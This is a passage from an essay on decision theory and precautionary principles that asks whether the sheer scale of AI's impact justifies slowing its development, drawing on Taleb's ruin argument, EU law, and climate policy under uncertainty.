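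This looks like just what premise 4 needs. People give up a foreseen gain of 10, and nobody has named a mechanism or a probability. But the result changes if the bounds do:

| Caution's advantage in the catch-all state | Weighted-welfare rule | Worst regret from speed | Worst regret from caution | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 to 200 | No ranking | 40 | 10 | Caution |
| −200 to 200 | No ranking | 40 | 40 | Tie |
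| −200 to 20 | Speed | 4 | 40 | Speed |
| 60 to 200 | Caution | 40 | 10 | Caution |

The case for caution depends on the asymmetry of the bounds, not on how little people know. People know less with bounds of −200 and 200 than with bounds of −20 and 200, but the wider bounds remove the reason for caution. Giving the catch-all state more weight doesn't restore it, since even at a weight of 1 the worst regret is 200 either way.

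The rule is also very sensitive to small changes in the bounds when both are large. With a lower bound of −190, caution wins 38 to 40, and with −210, speed wins 40 to 42. People would have to know, to within about 5%, the extremes of something nobody has described. For AI, both extremes are enormous, since either speed or caution might lead to extinction. Someone who sets both bounds at the value of the whole human future gets a tie.

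Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose a weight for the catch-all state, and they plan to find out whether real decision makers consider such weights useful.

A simpler rule is *maximin*, under which people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. It ignores how likely that outcome is and what they give up to avoid it. If extinction is possible whether AI develops quickly or slowly, the worst outcomes are the same and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Dominitz and Manski also reject a weighted version. If every outcome has positive welfare, assigning a weight of zero to a state that everyone agrees can't happen gives every option a score of zero. That is the lowest possible score, so all the options tie.

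Sunstein is a critic of the precautionary principle, but according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), he accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can tell how likely it is. But a margin of safety helps only if people know which direction is safer, and in the tie between −200 and 200 they don't.

### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) offer a reason to think the bounds aren't symmetrical. Some losses are *ruin*, meaning that the system can't recover from them, as when a gambler loses all his money and can't keep playing to win it back. They argue that if an action might bring ruin to a whole society or the living world, the people who propose it should have to show that it is almost certainly safe. For smaller dangers, they accept ordinary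 cost-benefit analysis.

Their basic point is about repetition. If an action has a probability p of causing ruin each time, and the risks are independent, the chance of ruin within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of 1 in 10,000 sounds small, but it adds up:

| Number of attempts | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

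They also argue that ignorance is itself a reason for caution when ruin is possible. Suppose the result of a project follows a bell curve centred on a gain of 10, and society can't recover from anything below −100. If the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 30, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 8,000. If people become less sure of the result and the standard deviation doubles to 60, the chance rises to about 1 in 30, although the average result is still a gain of 10. The chance of an equally extreme good result rises by the same amount, but this doesn't cancel the added risk, because later gains can't reverse ruin. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion about climate change.

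This answers the problem of symmetrical bounds, because wider uncertainty now counts against the project. But it works only if the alternative is less uncertain or further from ruin. If society without the project also faces a wide range of outcomes, people have to compare the chance of ruin with the project to the chance without it.

#### Connected systems and fat tails

To find out which actions risk ruin, Taleb and colleagues look at how harm spreads. Human weight has a *thin tail*, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth has a *fat tail*, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion. In mathematical terms, if n losses come from the same fat-tailed distribution, then

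P(total loss > x) / P(largest single loss > x) → 1 as x grows

This means a very large total almost always comes from one very large loss. Past averages are then a poor guide, because they may come from years without such a loss.

Connections can produce fat tails. Imagine a hundred banks that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all depend on one computer supplier and fail only when it does, the chance that all hundred fail together is 1%. In both cases, an average of one bank fails per year.

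Taleb and colleagues argue that people can see whether a risk is systemic without knowing its specifics. Their example is the nineteenth-century potato famine. Much of Ireland depended on a single variety of potato, so a disease that killed one plant could kill nearly all of them. Someone could have seen that danger without having heard of the blight. This method of identifying a risk from the structure of a system is the most useful thing the ruin argument offers to the argument from scale.

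How far a harm can spread is different from how severe it is. Taleb and colleagues call for severe limits on genetically modified crops because the crops can cross with wild plants and spread around the world. They worry less about small amounts of nuclear power, since most of the damage from an accident would be local. The statistician Andrew Gelman was sympathetic to their general approach and agreed that people should treat risks that strike everyone at once differently from car crashes. Several of his readers were less convinced. One asked what extra pesticide in food had to do with ruin, and another cited a review which found that modified crops had increased yields by 22% on average. A crop can spread worldwide without being dangerous, and so can an AI model.

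#### Infinite losses

Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it is permanent. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit could outweigh. But this makes a 1 in 10 chance of ruin no worse than a 1 in a trillion chance. And if every option carries some risk of ruin, every option has infinite expected harm, so the calculation can't rank them.

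Critics often complain that a rule like this would stop people from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that a traffic accident doesn't spread to the rest of humanity. They add that the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, so people can treat the risk of ruin from everyday acts as practically zero. This answers the objection about crossing the road, but it doesn't help with AI, because neither fast nor slow development has a comparable record.

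Some philosophers replace infinity with a *lexical* ranking, in which people first compare the chances of catastrophe and consider other benefits only to break a tie. Alphabetical order works the same way, since the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, use this approach to work out how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes. A lexical ranking can rank fast and slow AI even if both might end in catastrophe, but only if people know which chance is smaller.

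The ranking is also extreme. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that, without an exception for small risks, any increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. But if people ignore every risk below one in a million, a company could split a project with a 1 in 10,000 risk into a thousand steps, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million, and get approval for them all. The paper proves that two kinds of exception each violate a condition that a good rule should meet. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that the lexical approach allows circular choices, paralyses people, or gives extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value.

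It seems better to treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss. One of Gelman's readers suggested this, arguing that even all the lives that will ever exist have a finite total value. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends a compatible principle and applies it to AI: the worse a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For example, if extinction is a million times as bad as a slowdown, a slowdown that lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a million is worthwhile.

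That standard is very easy to meet, so it could justify a costly policy on little evidence. But the same calculation would count just as strongly against a slowdown that raised the chance of extinction.

Some people will also distrust any argument that rests entirely on a one-in-a-million chance. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that rejecting such arguments has uncomfortable consequences too. If tiny chances of huge stakes can outweigh everything else, people face versions of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Denying that they can usually requires people to be implausibly averse to risk, and may make what people ought to do depend on events in distant parts of the universe that they can't affect.

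#### When refusing also risks ruin

The classic reply to Pascal is that some other god might punish people for believing in the wrong one. *Pascal's Wager*, a set of study notes, describes how the philosopher Neil Manson applied this reply to precaution, arguing that the remedy might also lead to a catastrophe. *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Forrester argues there that present knowledge is full of mistakes, some of which could destroy civilisation, and that people can protect themselves only by learning faster. Disasters can also happen without new technology, as when the Black Death killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population.

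Taleb and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that people will starve without genetically modified crops. They compare this argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They blame hunger on bad policy, and calculate that the American corn used for ethanol could feed two thirds of a billion people. More generally, they think people should not use a risky technology to solve a problem that has a simpler solution.

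This is a good answer when a simpler solution exists. Governments can grow less corn for fuel, but they may have no simple way to stop an engineered virus. The answer also depends on a contrast between ruin and a lesser harm such as poverty, but Forrester objects that ruin is possible either way.

When humanity already faces a risk that recurs every year, going ahead with AI can even be the safer choice. Suppose the chance of ruin is 0.1% a year, and AI would halve it but add a one-off risk of 1%. Ignoring compounding, AI would reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points a year, which would offset the one-off risk after 20 years. A five-year delay would forgo 0.25 points of that reduction, so it would be worthwhile only if it cut the one-off risk from 1% to below 0.75%. These figures are invented, but any real decision to slow AI down involves the same comparison.

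Taleb and colleagues are also wary of precautions that add something new, because they think interventions to prevent a disaster tend to have unforeseen effects. They prefer to remove the dangerous activity or put up barriers that stop harm from spreading. A company that decides not to build a model follows this advice, but creating a global authority with the power to inspect every data centre would go against it.

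#### One gamble or many

A small risk of losing everything becomes a large one only if it is taken many times. If humanity goes through the transition to advanced AI only once, the relevant figure in the example is 1 in 10,000, not the near-certainty at the bottom of the table.

Taleb and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that if a one-off risk seems reasonable, the next one will too, so people should judge the whole policy of taking such risks. That is a good reason to add up the risks, but the total doesn't have to approach 100%. If the first risk is 1 in 10,000 and each new one is half as large as the last, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. A society that used each technology to make the next one safer might limit its total risk in a similar way.

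A single AI transition could also involve many gambles. If ten companies each released four models a year for a decade, they would release 400. If each model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the total chance would be 3.9%. At 1 in a million, it would be 0.04%. The size and speed of the change don't show which risk per model is closer to the truth.

The formula also assumes that each release carries a separate risk. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all models share a fatal flaw, and that any release would expose it. The chance of ruin would then stay at 1 in 10,000 from the first release to the four hundredth.

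Experience won't soon show whether releases carry a risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues warn that surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make it safe. Similarly, if each of the 400 releases carried an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, there would still be a 96% chance that all of them passed harmlessly. It would take about 30,000 harmless releases to make a risk of that size look doubtful. Until then, anyone who wants to estimate the risk needs a threat model that explains how a release could cause ruin.

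## How much evidence precautionary principles require

Governments often have to act before anyone can estimate a risk, and since the 1980s they have agreed on rules for doing so, which are versions of the precautionary principle. If an established version allowed large sacrifices when nobody can say how a harm would happen, premise 4 would have good support.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel says philosophers divide precautionary principles into three parts, which specify how bad the harm must be, how much people must know about it, and what they should do. Suppose a parent keeps a baby away from a party because the host's son has measles. The harm is a serious illness, the evidence is a known case in the house, and the action is missing the party. The parent doesn't need to know that the baby would catch measles. But few parents would stay home just because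 something bad could happen at any party.

### Declarations on the environment

The World Charter for Nature, a non-binding text that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes closest to a rule without an evidence requirement. It says that activities should not proceed "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood". This clause applies to activities that are likely to pose a significant risk to nature, so somebody must first show that such a risk is likely. Without that limit, the clause would stop AI and almost everything else, because nobody fully understands the effects of anything new.

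Ten years later, governments agreed on a milder rule in Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. (The UN climate convention of the same year has a similar rule.) A minister can still refuse to act because the evidence is very thin, since the principle sets no minimum level of evidence.

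Critics call weak versions like this trivial, because no reasonable person would wait for complete certainty. But regulators have waited for something close to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose dangers regulators often disregarded until scientists had proved that it caused lung disease.

The word "cost-effective" in Principle 15 matters more for AI. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* quotes almost the same sentence, without that word, from a text European ministers had approved at Bergen in 1990. Engineers judge whether a flood barrier is cost-effective by estimating how much damage it would prevent. Nobody can make that estimate for a harm that nobody has described. A defender of the argument from scale can therefore use Principle 15 against people who demand certainty,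 but not to support any particular expensive measure.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wanted precautions even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The words "some" and "fully" suggest they meant causes that are partly understood. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, omits "fully" when it quotes the statement in an essay on AI, which makes the rule seem to require less evidence than it does. Even so, the essay concludes that AI clearly meets the harm condition but may not meet the knowledge condition.

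### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets a minimum standard of evidence. Before invoking the principle, officials must identify potentially dangerous effects and obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. They can then act on a causal link that scientists suspect but haven't demonstrated, even without a probability. They can also rely on a minority of scientists, provided those scientists are credible and reputable.

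The argument from scale fails at the first step if nobody has identified a dangerous effect. Naming "great disruption" as the effect wouldn't help, because scientists couldn't do much with so general a description, just as a doctor couldn't order a blood test for "illness".

The Commission also wants officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and to review their measures as scientists learn more. A government can lift a ban on a food additive, for example, when tests show that the additive is safe. It would be hard to review a precaution against an unspecified harm from AI in this way, because officials would not know what to test for.

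For medicines, pesticides and food additives, many countries go further and treat a product as dangerous until its maker shows that it is safe. A company must pay for years of trials even if nobody knows of a mechanism by which its new drug could hurt someone. But regulators know to check patients' livers and hearts because they have long experience of how drugs in general hurt people. The Commission says that governments can't extend this burden of proof to all products. A similar system for AI would need a list of things to check, and drawing up that list would require threat models.

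### The Pfizer case

European judges tested these ideas in a dispute about animal feed. For many years, farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to feed to make their animals grow faster and eat less. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It belongs to the streptogramins, a family of drugs that doctors use to treat some human infections. Scientists feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to it and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, which would leave doctors with one fewer treatment.

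Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, traces the dispute over virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed. Denmark banned it in feed after the country's veterinary laboratory warned about resistance. The laboratory admitted that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors weren't yet using streptogramins, but said they might need them later. In July 1998 the European Union's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that Denmark's data did not justify the ban. Danish officials then submitted new evidence, from an experiment on live rats, that resistance could spread. The committee replied that the experiment added nothing new. In December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed anyway, and Pfizer sued.

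In a ruling on September 11, 2002, the Court of First Instance said that a government can't base a preventive measure on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on "mere conjecture". According to the Court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), a risk involves some probability of the negative effects that the measure "is specifically designed to prevent". A government that defended a slowdown of AI under this rule would have to say which effects the slowdown was meant to prevent.

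Yet Pfizer lost, because the Council had a suspected mechanism and three scientific studies that supported it. The studies didn't settle the matter, but the judges thought the principle would be pointless if governments had to wait for the harm to happen. Pfizer argued that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, and that resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. The judges answered that resistance had appeared around the world, and that protecting especially vulnerable patients was a legitimate aim. They also regarded resistance as virtually irreversible, which made waiting more dangerous.

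The ban survived partly because the judges gave the Council a lot of freedom. They looked for an obvious error instead of deciding which scientists were right, and they let the Council depart from its committee's advice as long as it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The case therefore shows how much evidence a court required before letting governments act, which may be less than governments need to act wisely.

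A second judgment on the same day is more favorable to the argument from scale. The Court upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although nobody had asked the committee about it, because there was already enough evidence about related antibiotics. By the same reasoning, a government might not need separate evidence against every new AI model if the models share a feature that has proved dangerous, though it would need evidence about some of them.

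### Gardiner's realistic outcomes

Philosophers ask what a government ought to do, which is a separate question from what judges allow. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a core precautionary principle based on the maximin rule, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Used alone, maximin can be unreasonably cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible 8 points to avoid a possible loss of 1.

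Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or people's estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are in some adequate sense "realistic", so that only credible threats count.

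Gardiner uses home insurance as an everyday example. A family that insures its house cares little about what else it could have bought with the premium, but it couldn't bear to lose the house, and house fires do happen.

Steel leaves the last condition out of his short summary of Gardiner's principle, and without it the argument from scale seems much closer to satisfying the principle. AI meets the condition about unknown likelihoods, but a harm that nobody has described can hardly count as a credible threat. The condition about gains is also a problem, because someone with a sick child may care enormously about the cures that faster progress could bring, and slowing AI wouldn't guarantee a safe minimum anyway.

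Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has almost no drawbacks, nearly every decision rule recommends it, so the core principle gives little guidance in hard cases such as slowing AI.

### Shue's mechanism

Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes about climate change, allows for larger sacrifices. In 2010 he named three conditions that together require prompt and robust action: the possible losses are massive, their likelihood passes a threshold, and the costs of prevention are not excessive. *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (Shue 2015) quotes and defends these conditions.

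Nobody has to calculate a probability to show that the threshold has been passed. Shue points out that an unknown probability isn't necessarily a small one. Under his "anti-paranoia requirement", we must instead know that "the mechanism by which the losses would occur is well understood" and that the conditions for it to work "are accumulating". Study notes on Shue's *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* illustrate this with the idea that all the oxygen on Earth might burst into flame, which would be a disaster but has no known mechanism.

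Shue judges costs against both the size of the loss and the other uses of the money. A price that would be too high to prevent one extra hurricane a year might be reasonable to save dozens of cities from flooding. But it would be wrong to spend the money that way if people needed it to prevent mass starvation.

The argument from scale fails Shue's test by definition, because it includes no mechanism. However, Shue claims only that his conditions are sufficient for a duty to act, not that they are necessary. Someone whose case doesn't meet them might still be right to take precautions, but would need a different argument.

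Shue's own experience shows that a strict threshold can lead to delay, and that the last chance to prevent a disaster can pass long before the disaster happens. In 2010 he set aside the most catastrophic dangers, including the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, partly to avoid alarmism. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had judged in 2007 that a collapse was unlikely this century. Shue reports that in 2014 researchers found the collapse had become irreversible, although it would probably take two or three centuries.

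A defender of the argument from scale could likewise say that, with AI, it may be too late by the time people can see the conditions building up. This is a good reason to be less strict about visible conditions, but not to drop the requirement for a known mechanism. The glaciologist J. H. Mercer warned in 1978 that warming from fossil fuels could melt the West Antarctic ice, so people had a known mechanism to act on for decades.

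Other philosophers require less evidence. David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against any threat that is plausible and serious, and a plausible threat can be extremely unlikely. Scientists can argue for plausibility from analogy or precedent, so the disaster that followed the first regular voyages between Europe and the Americas might support the argument from scale. But reasonable measures have to be proportional and cost-effective, which is difficult to show when the threat is very general.

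Read, who also worked with Taleb on the ruin version of precaution, requires the least evidence. He thinks people don't need detailed models if an activity has a small upside and an open-ended downside. He and Taleb agree that uncertainty itself is a reason for caution. Read still usually wants science to indicate a real possibility of disaster, not merely a logical one, but he would avoid new forms of pollution even without any evidence of harm.

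That exception does permit precaution without any mechanism. It is reasonable for pollution, since nobody wants pollution for its own sake and people already know that many kinds are harmful. It doesn't transfer easily to AI, because the same models that might do harm also do work people want.

### Precautions that forbid themselves

Ethics Unwrapped reports that Cass Sunstein calls the precautionary principle "hopelessly vague" about how much precaution to take. He also objects that strong versions forbid every option, including the precautions themselves, because regulations can do harm too. For example, rules that slowed AI might delay a vaccine.

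Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice some dangers more than others. They often trust natural things over new ones, although natural things such as tobacco can be harmful, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a gain. Both habits could make the argument from scale seem stronger than it is.

Neil Manson objects that the remedy might also lead to a catastrophe, and his objection applies even to catastrophes that are barely possible. For example, a treaty to slow AI might lead to a war over suspected cheating. The bare possibilities on each side then cancel out, as in Hansson's test of alternative effects.

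One reply is to ignore any threat that lacks a minimum amount of evidence. This works against Manson if the imagined catastrophes fall below that minimum. It doesn't fully answer Sunstein, because a precaution can itself cause harms that are well supported by evidence. Steel discusses doctors who give patients antibiotics before surgery. There is good evidence that this prevents infections, and also that heavy use of antibiotics makes bacteria resistant. Infection and resistance both meet the minimum, so the principle still supports both giving and withholding the antibiotics.

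The philosopher Per Sandin suggested that precaution always concerns a particular danger, in this case infection, so resistance doesn't count. Steel replies, rightly, that doctors have no good reason to ignore a serious side effect. Other defenders argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a government also acts when it regulates, so this argument doesn't excuse the harm its regulation causes.

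Read answers that people should judge precautions as a whole. Someone who never leaves home avoids being hit by a car but suffers from lack of exercise, so staying in isn't cautious. This is sensible, but it means people have to compare the dangers on both sides.

Steel offers a way to make the comparison by dividing proportionality into two requirements, according to the review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Consistency* requires that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires, roughly, choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

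The argument from scale is hard to sustain if we apply standards of evidence consistently, because a standard low enough to count the unspecified harms of AI also counts the unspecified harms of the precaution. Suppose a government decides to stop anything that nobody can rule out as a cause of catastrophe. This rule would stop rapid AI development, but it would also stop the creation of a world authority with the power to halt AI, since nobody can rule out that such an authority would become a tyranny. Now suppose the government acts only if scientists can describe a credible route to catastrophe. A slowdown might pass this test if the dangers of AI were credible and those of the slowdown were not. But the argument from scale would not support the slowdown, because it describes no route to catastrophe.

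### Whether a structural account is enough

Defenders of the argument from scale can offer more than a bare possibility if they add a structural account of how damage would spread.

| Version | Evidence it requires | Scale alone | With a structural account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | A threat; no lower limit | Passes on certainty, fails on cost-effectiveness | Passes if people can estimate what the measure prevents |
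| European Commission | An identified effect and a scientific evaluation | Fails | Passes if scientists can study the structure |
| Pfizer judgment | Scientific support beyond conjecture | Fails | Passes with measurements, probably not with models alone |
| Gardiner | Realistic outcomes | Fails | May pass, but the lost gains still matter |
| Shue | A well-understood mechanism whose conditions are building up | Fails | Passes if the possible triggers are familiar and the losses massive |
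| Steel | The same standard for the harm and the precaution | Fails | May pass for gradual measures |

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a few navigation practices fit people's judgements about precaution better than his principle does. Ships also illustrate a structural account. International rules require them to travel at a safe speed, which means going slower in fog. A captain may lose hours this way without knowing whether a tanker, a fishing boat or nothing at all is ahead. The delay is still reasonable, because collisions are a familiar danger, other ships are often in the way, and a slower ship can stop in time. A warning only that the sea might contain something unimaginable would give the captain no more reason to slow down than to speed up.

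Some risks from AI resemble the fog. If most hospitals in a country relied on the same AI system, one fault could disrupt all of them. Officials wouldn't need to predict the fault, because software fails often and for many reasons, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. They could count the hospitals and find out how long each could work without the system. The European Commission's guidelines would allow them to act on that evidence. The Council's evidence in the Pfizer case was similar, since nobody knew on which farm dangerous resistance would appear.

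Less evidence supports the claim that AI will change society faster than people can adapt. Rate-induced tipping occurs in the models, but Shue's test requires an understanding of how it works in a society and evidence that the conditions for it are building up. A court that followed the Pfizer judgment would probably treat the equations alone as conjecture. Measurements could change that, for instance if they showed that regulators were taking longer each year to examine new systems while companies released them faster.

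Such evidence would also help with consistency. A government could adopt a rule against changes that happen faster than people can correct mistakes. Fast AI might break this rule, while a gradual slowdown probably would not. An overnight ban might also break it if hospitals and banks already depended on AI.

The sacrifice still has to match the harm. Evidence that many hospitals could fail together would justify paying for backup systems or limiting how many hospitals use one supplier. It wouldn't justify holding back AI research everywhere, because most hospitals could keep working without that system. Anyone who wants the larger sacrifice has to show how a failure could spread much further or do irreparable damage.

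## How climate policy acted while its models were disputed

Climate policy is the best-known case of governments agreeing to restrain a useful activity while experts still disagreed about how much harm the activity would do, so it is the obvious precedent for premise 4. But people distrusted three kinds of model, and some deserved more trust than others.

### Three kinds of model

Forecasting the damage from climate change takes three steps. Forecasters predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Scientists then use physical models to estimate how far the planet will warm, and economists use damage models to estimate what the warming will cost.

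The central number in the physical models is *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays there. In 1979 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has given the later estimates:

| Year | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 1990 | 1.5–4.5 °C |
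| 2007 | 2–4.5 °C |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2021 | 2.5–4 °C |

Since 2007 the panel has called these ranges "likely", which means at least a two-in-three chance. It based the narrower 2021 range on measured warming, traces of ancient climates and studies of processes such as cloud formation. It did not take the range directly from the big computer models, some of which gave sensitivities above 5 °C.

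For more than thirty years, scientists hardly narrowed the range. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the range to little more than a back-of-the-envelope estimate and attributes its persistence more to social and political causes than to statistics. The essay also criticises modellers for often treating the spread of results from several institutes' models as the range of possible error. Because the models share approximations and data, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

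Physical models are worst at local detail. Twelve of them forecast anything from 60% less rain to 10% more for English summers late this century. They can also miss short-term changes in global temperature. According to Issues in Science and Technology, 111 of 114 simulations failed to predict a slowdown in warming that lasted about 15 years. Over longer periods they have done much better. Harvey and Waldman (2025), in *EPA attacks climate science. Here are the facts*, cite a 2019 study which found that most of the global models scientists used between 1970 and 2007 closely predicted the warming that followed.

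Damage models have no such record, because nobody has lived in a world 3 °C warmer. William Nordhaus won a Nobel prize for work that includes DICE, a joint model of the climate and the economy. Its 2016 version calculates the percentage of world output lost to warming as 0.236 times the square of the warming in °C. Martin Weitzman, the economist who studied fat tails, suggested a curve that rises much faster at high temperatures.

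| Warming | Output lost, Nordhaus's curve | Output lost, Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 50% |

These curves nearly agree at every temperature people have lived through, so we can't use experience to choose between them. Economists also disagree about how much to discount losses to later generations. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, used a rate of about 1.4% a year. At that rate, a $100 loss a century from now counts as $25 today. At 4%, which is closer to Nordhaus's choice, it counts as $2. Stern called for urgent cuts in emissions and Nordhaus for more gradual ones. Stern and Simon Dietz later changed some assumptions in Nordhaus's own model, and the results supported more urgent cuts.

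Emissions forecasts have a different weakness, since people can make them false on purpose. Many studies used a worst case in which governments do nothing and the world warms by as much as 5 °C by 2100. Harvey and Waldman accept that this is now unlikely, but they add that many more studies looked at warming of 1.5 or 2 °C and also found serious harm.

Someone can therefore reject one kind of model and keep the others. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology harshly criticizes a report that forecast violent crime in individual American counties up to 2100, and it rejects economic models as a guide to policy. But it also finds strong reasons in theory and observation to act against climate change.

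### What governments agreed to in 1992

In June 1992 more than 150 governments signed the UN climate convention, although the estimated range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was as wide as it had been in 1979. Two years earlier, the IPCC had judged that scientists probably wouldn't detect the enhanced greenhouse effect beyond doubt in observations for another decade or more.

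Governments had evidence for acting despite the dispute, because scientists already understood the basic mechanism. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and an observatory in Hawaii had measured its rise in the air since 1958. The disputed estimates also all pointed to warming, ranging from 1.5 °C to 4.5 °C. Ministers who believed different figures could disagree about how much to spend, but they all expected warming and knew that lower emissions would reduce it.

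The convention's wording is closer to the argument from scale. The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" interference with the climate, and soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally. It doesn't name a temperature or a particular disaster, and it treats the speed of change as part of the danger.

The 1992 agreement required little sacrifice, however. Rich countries accepted only a loose aim of returning their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000, with no penalty for missing it. Binding limits came with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. The 1992 agreement is good evidence that governments will accept a general duty under wide uncertainty, but much weaker evidence that they will accept a large cost.

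### When uncertainty strengthens the case

Under some conditions, uncertainty about climate change makes the expected harm larger as well as harder to predict. This weakens the argument, often made by opponents of early action, that scientists should first reduce the uncertainty.

Suppose the damage from warming is proportional to the square of the temperature rise, T². If doubled carbon dioxide is certain to warm the planet by 3 °C, the damage is 9 units. If instead there is an even chance of 1.5 °C or 4.5 °C, the average warming is still 3 °C, but the expected damage is

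(1.5² + 4.5²) / 2 = 11.25

which is 25% more. The bad case adds 11.25 units to the original 9, while the good case takes away only 6.75. The result depends on the shape of the damage curve:

| Damage proportional to | Certain 3 °C | Even chance of 1.5 or 4.5 °C | Effect of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 1.73 | 1.67 | 3% less |
| T | 3 | 3 | None |
| T² | 9 | 11.25 | 25% more |
| T³ | 27 | 47.25 | 75% more |

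Uncertainty about warming raises the expected damage only if the damage curve is *convex*, meaning that each extra degree does more harm than the last. If it is, uncertainty also makes cutting emissions more valuable, because the cuts prevent the most warming in the same scenarios where each degree does the most harm.

But the damage curve is itself a model. The argument doesn't need an exact value for climate sensitivity, though it still depends on knowing that the second three degrees of warming would be worse than the first three. Some kinds of damage level off instead. Once a flood has reached the ceiling of a bungalow, another metre of water adds little to the owner's loss, and if a flood is sure to be deep, uncertainty about its depth might even lower the expected loss.

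There are good reasons, some from outside economics, to expect a convex curve for climate change. Crops, bodies and sea walls cope with a certain range of conditions and fail outside it. For example, American maize yields rise slowly with temperature up to about 29 °C and then drop steeply.

In a pair of papers called *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and co-authors (2014) showed that if each additional degree of warming does more damage than the last, greater uncertainty about climate sensitivity raises expected damage, whatever the central estimate. Disagreement among experts has a similar effect. In their simulations, greater uncertainty also made it more likely that a given cut in emissions would fail to keep warming under a limit such as 2 °C.

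They also considered sea walls, a case that requires no estimate of economic damage. A town that wants to flood no more often than it does now has to raise its wall by

m + s² / 2λ

where m is the expected rise in sea level, s is the standard deviation of that estimate, and λ (lambda) describes how quickly floods get rarer with height. If λ is 10 centimetres, each extra 10 centimetres of wall makes floods about 2.7 times rarer. With an expected rise of 50 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10, the town needs 55 centimetres of extra wall. If the standard deviation is 20 it needs 70, and if it is 30 it needs 95. The less the town knows about the future sea, the more it has to build. It can work out the height only because it has kept records of past floods.

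#### Two kinds of sceptic

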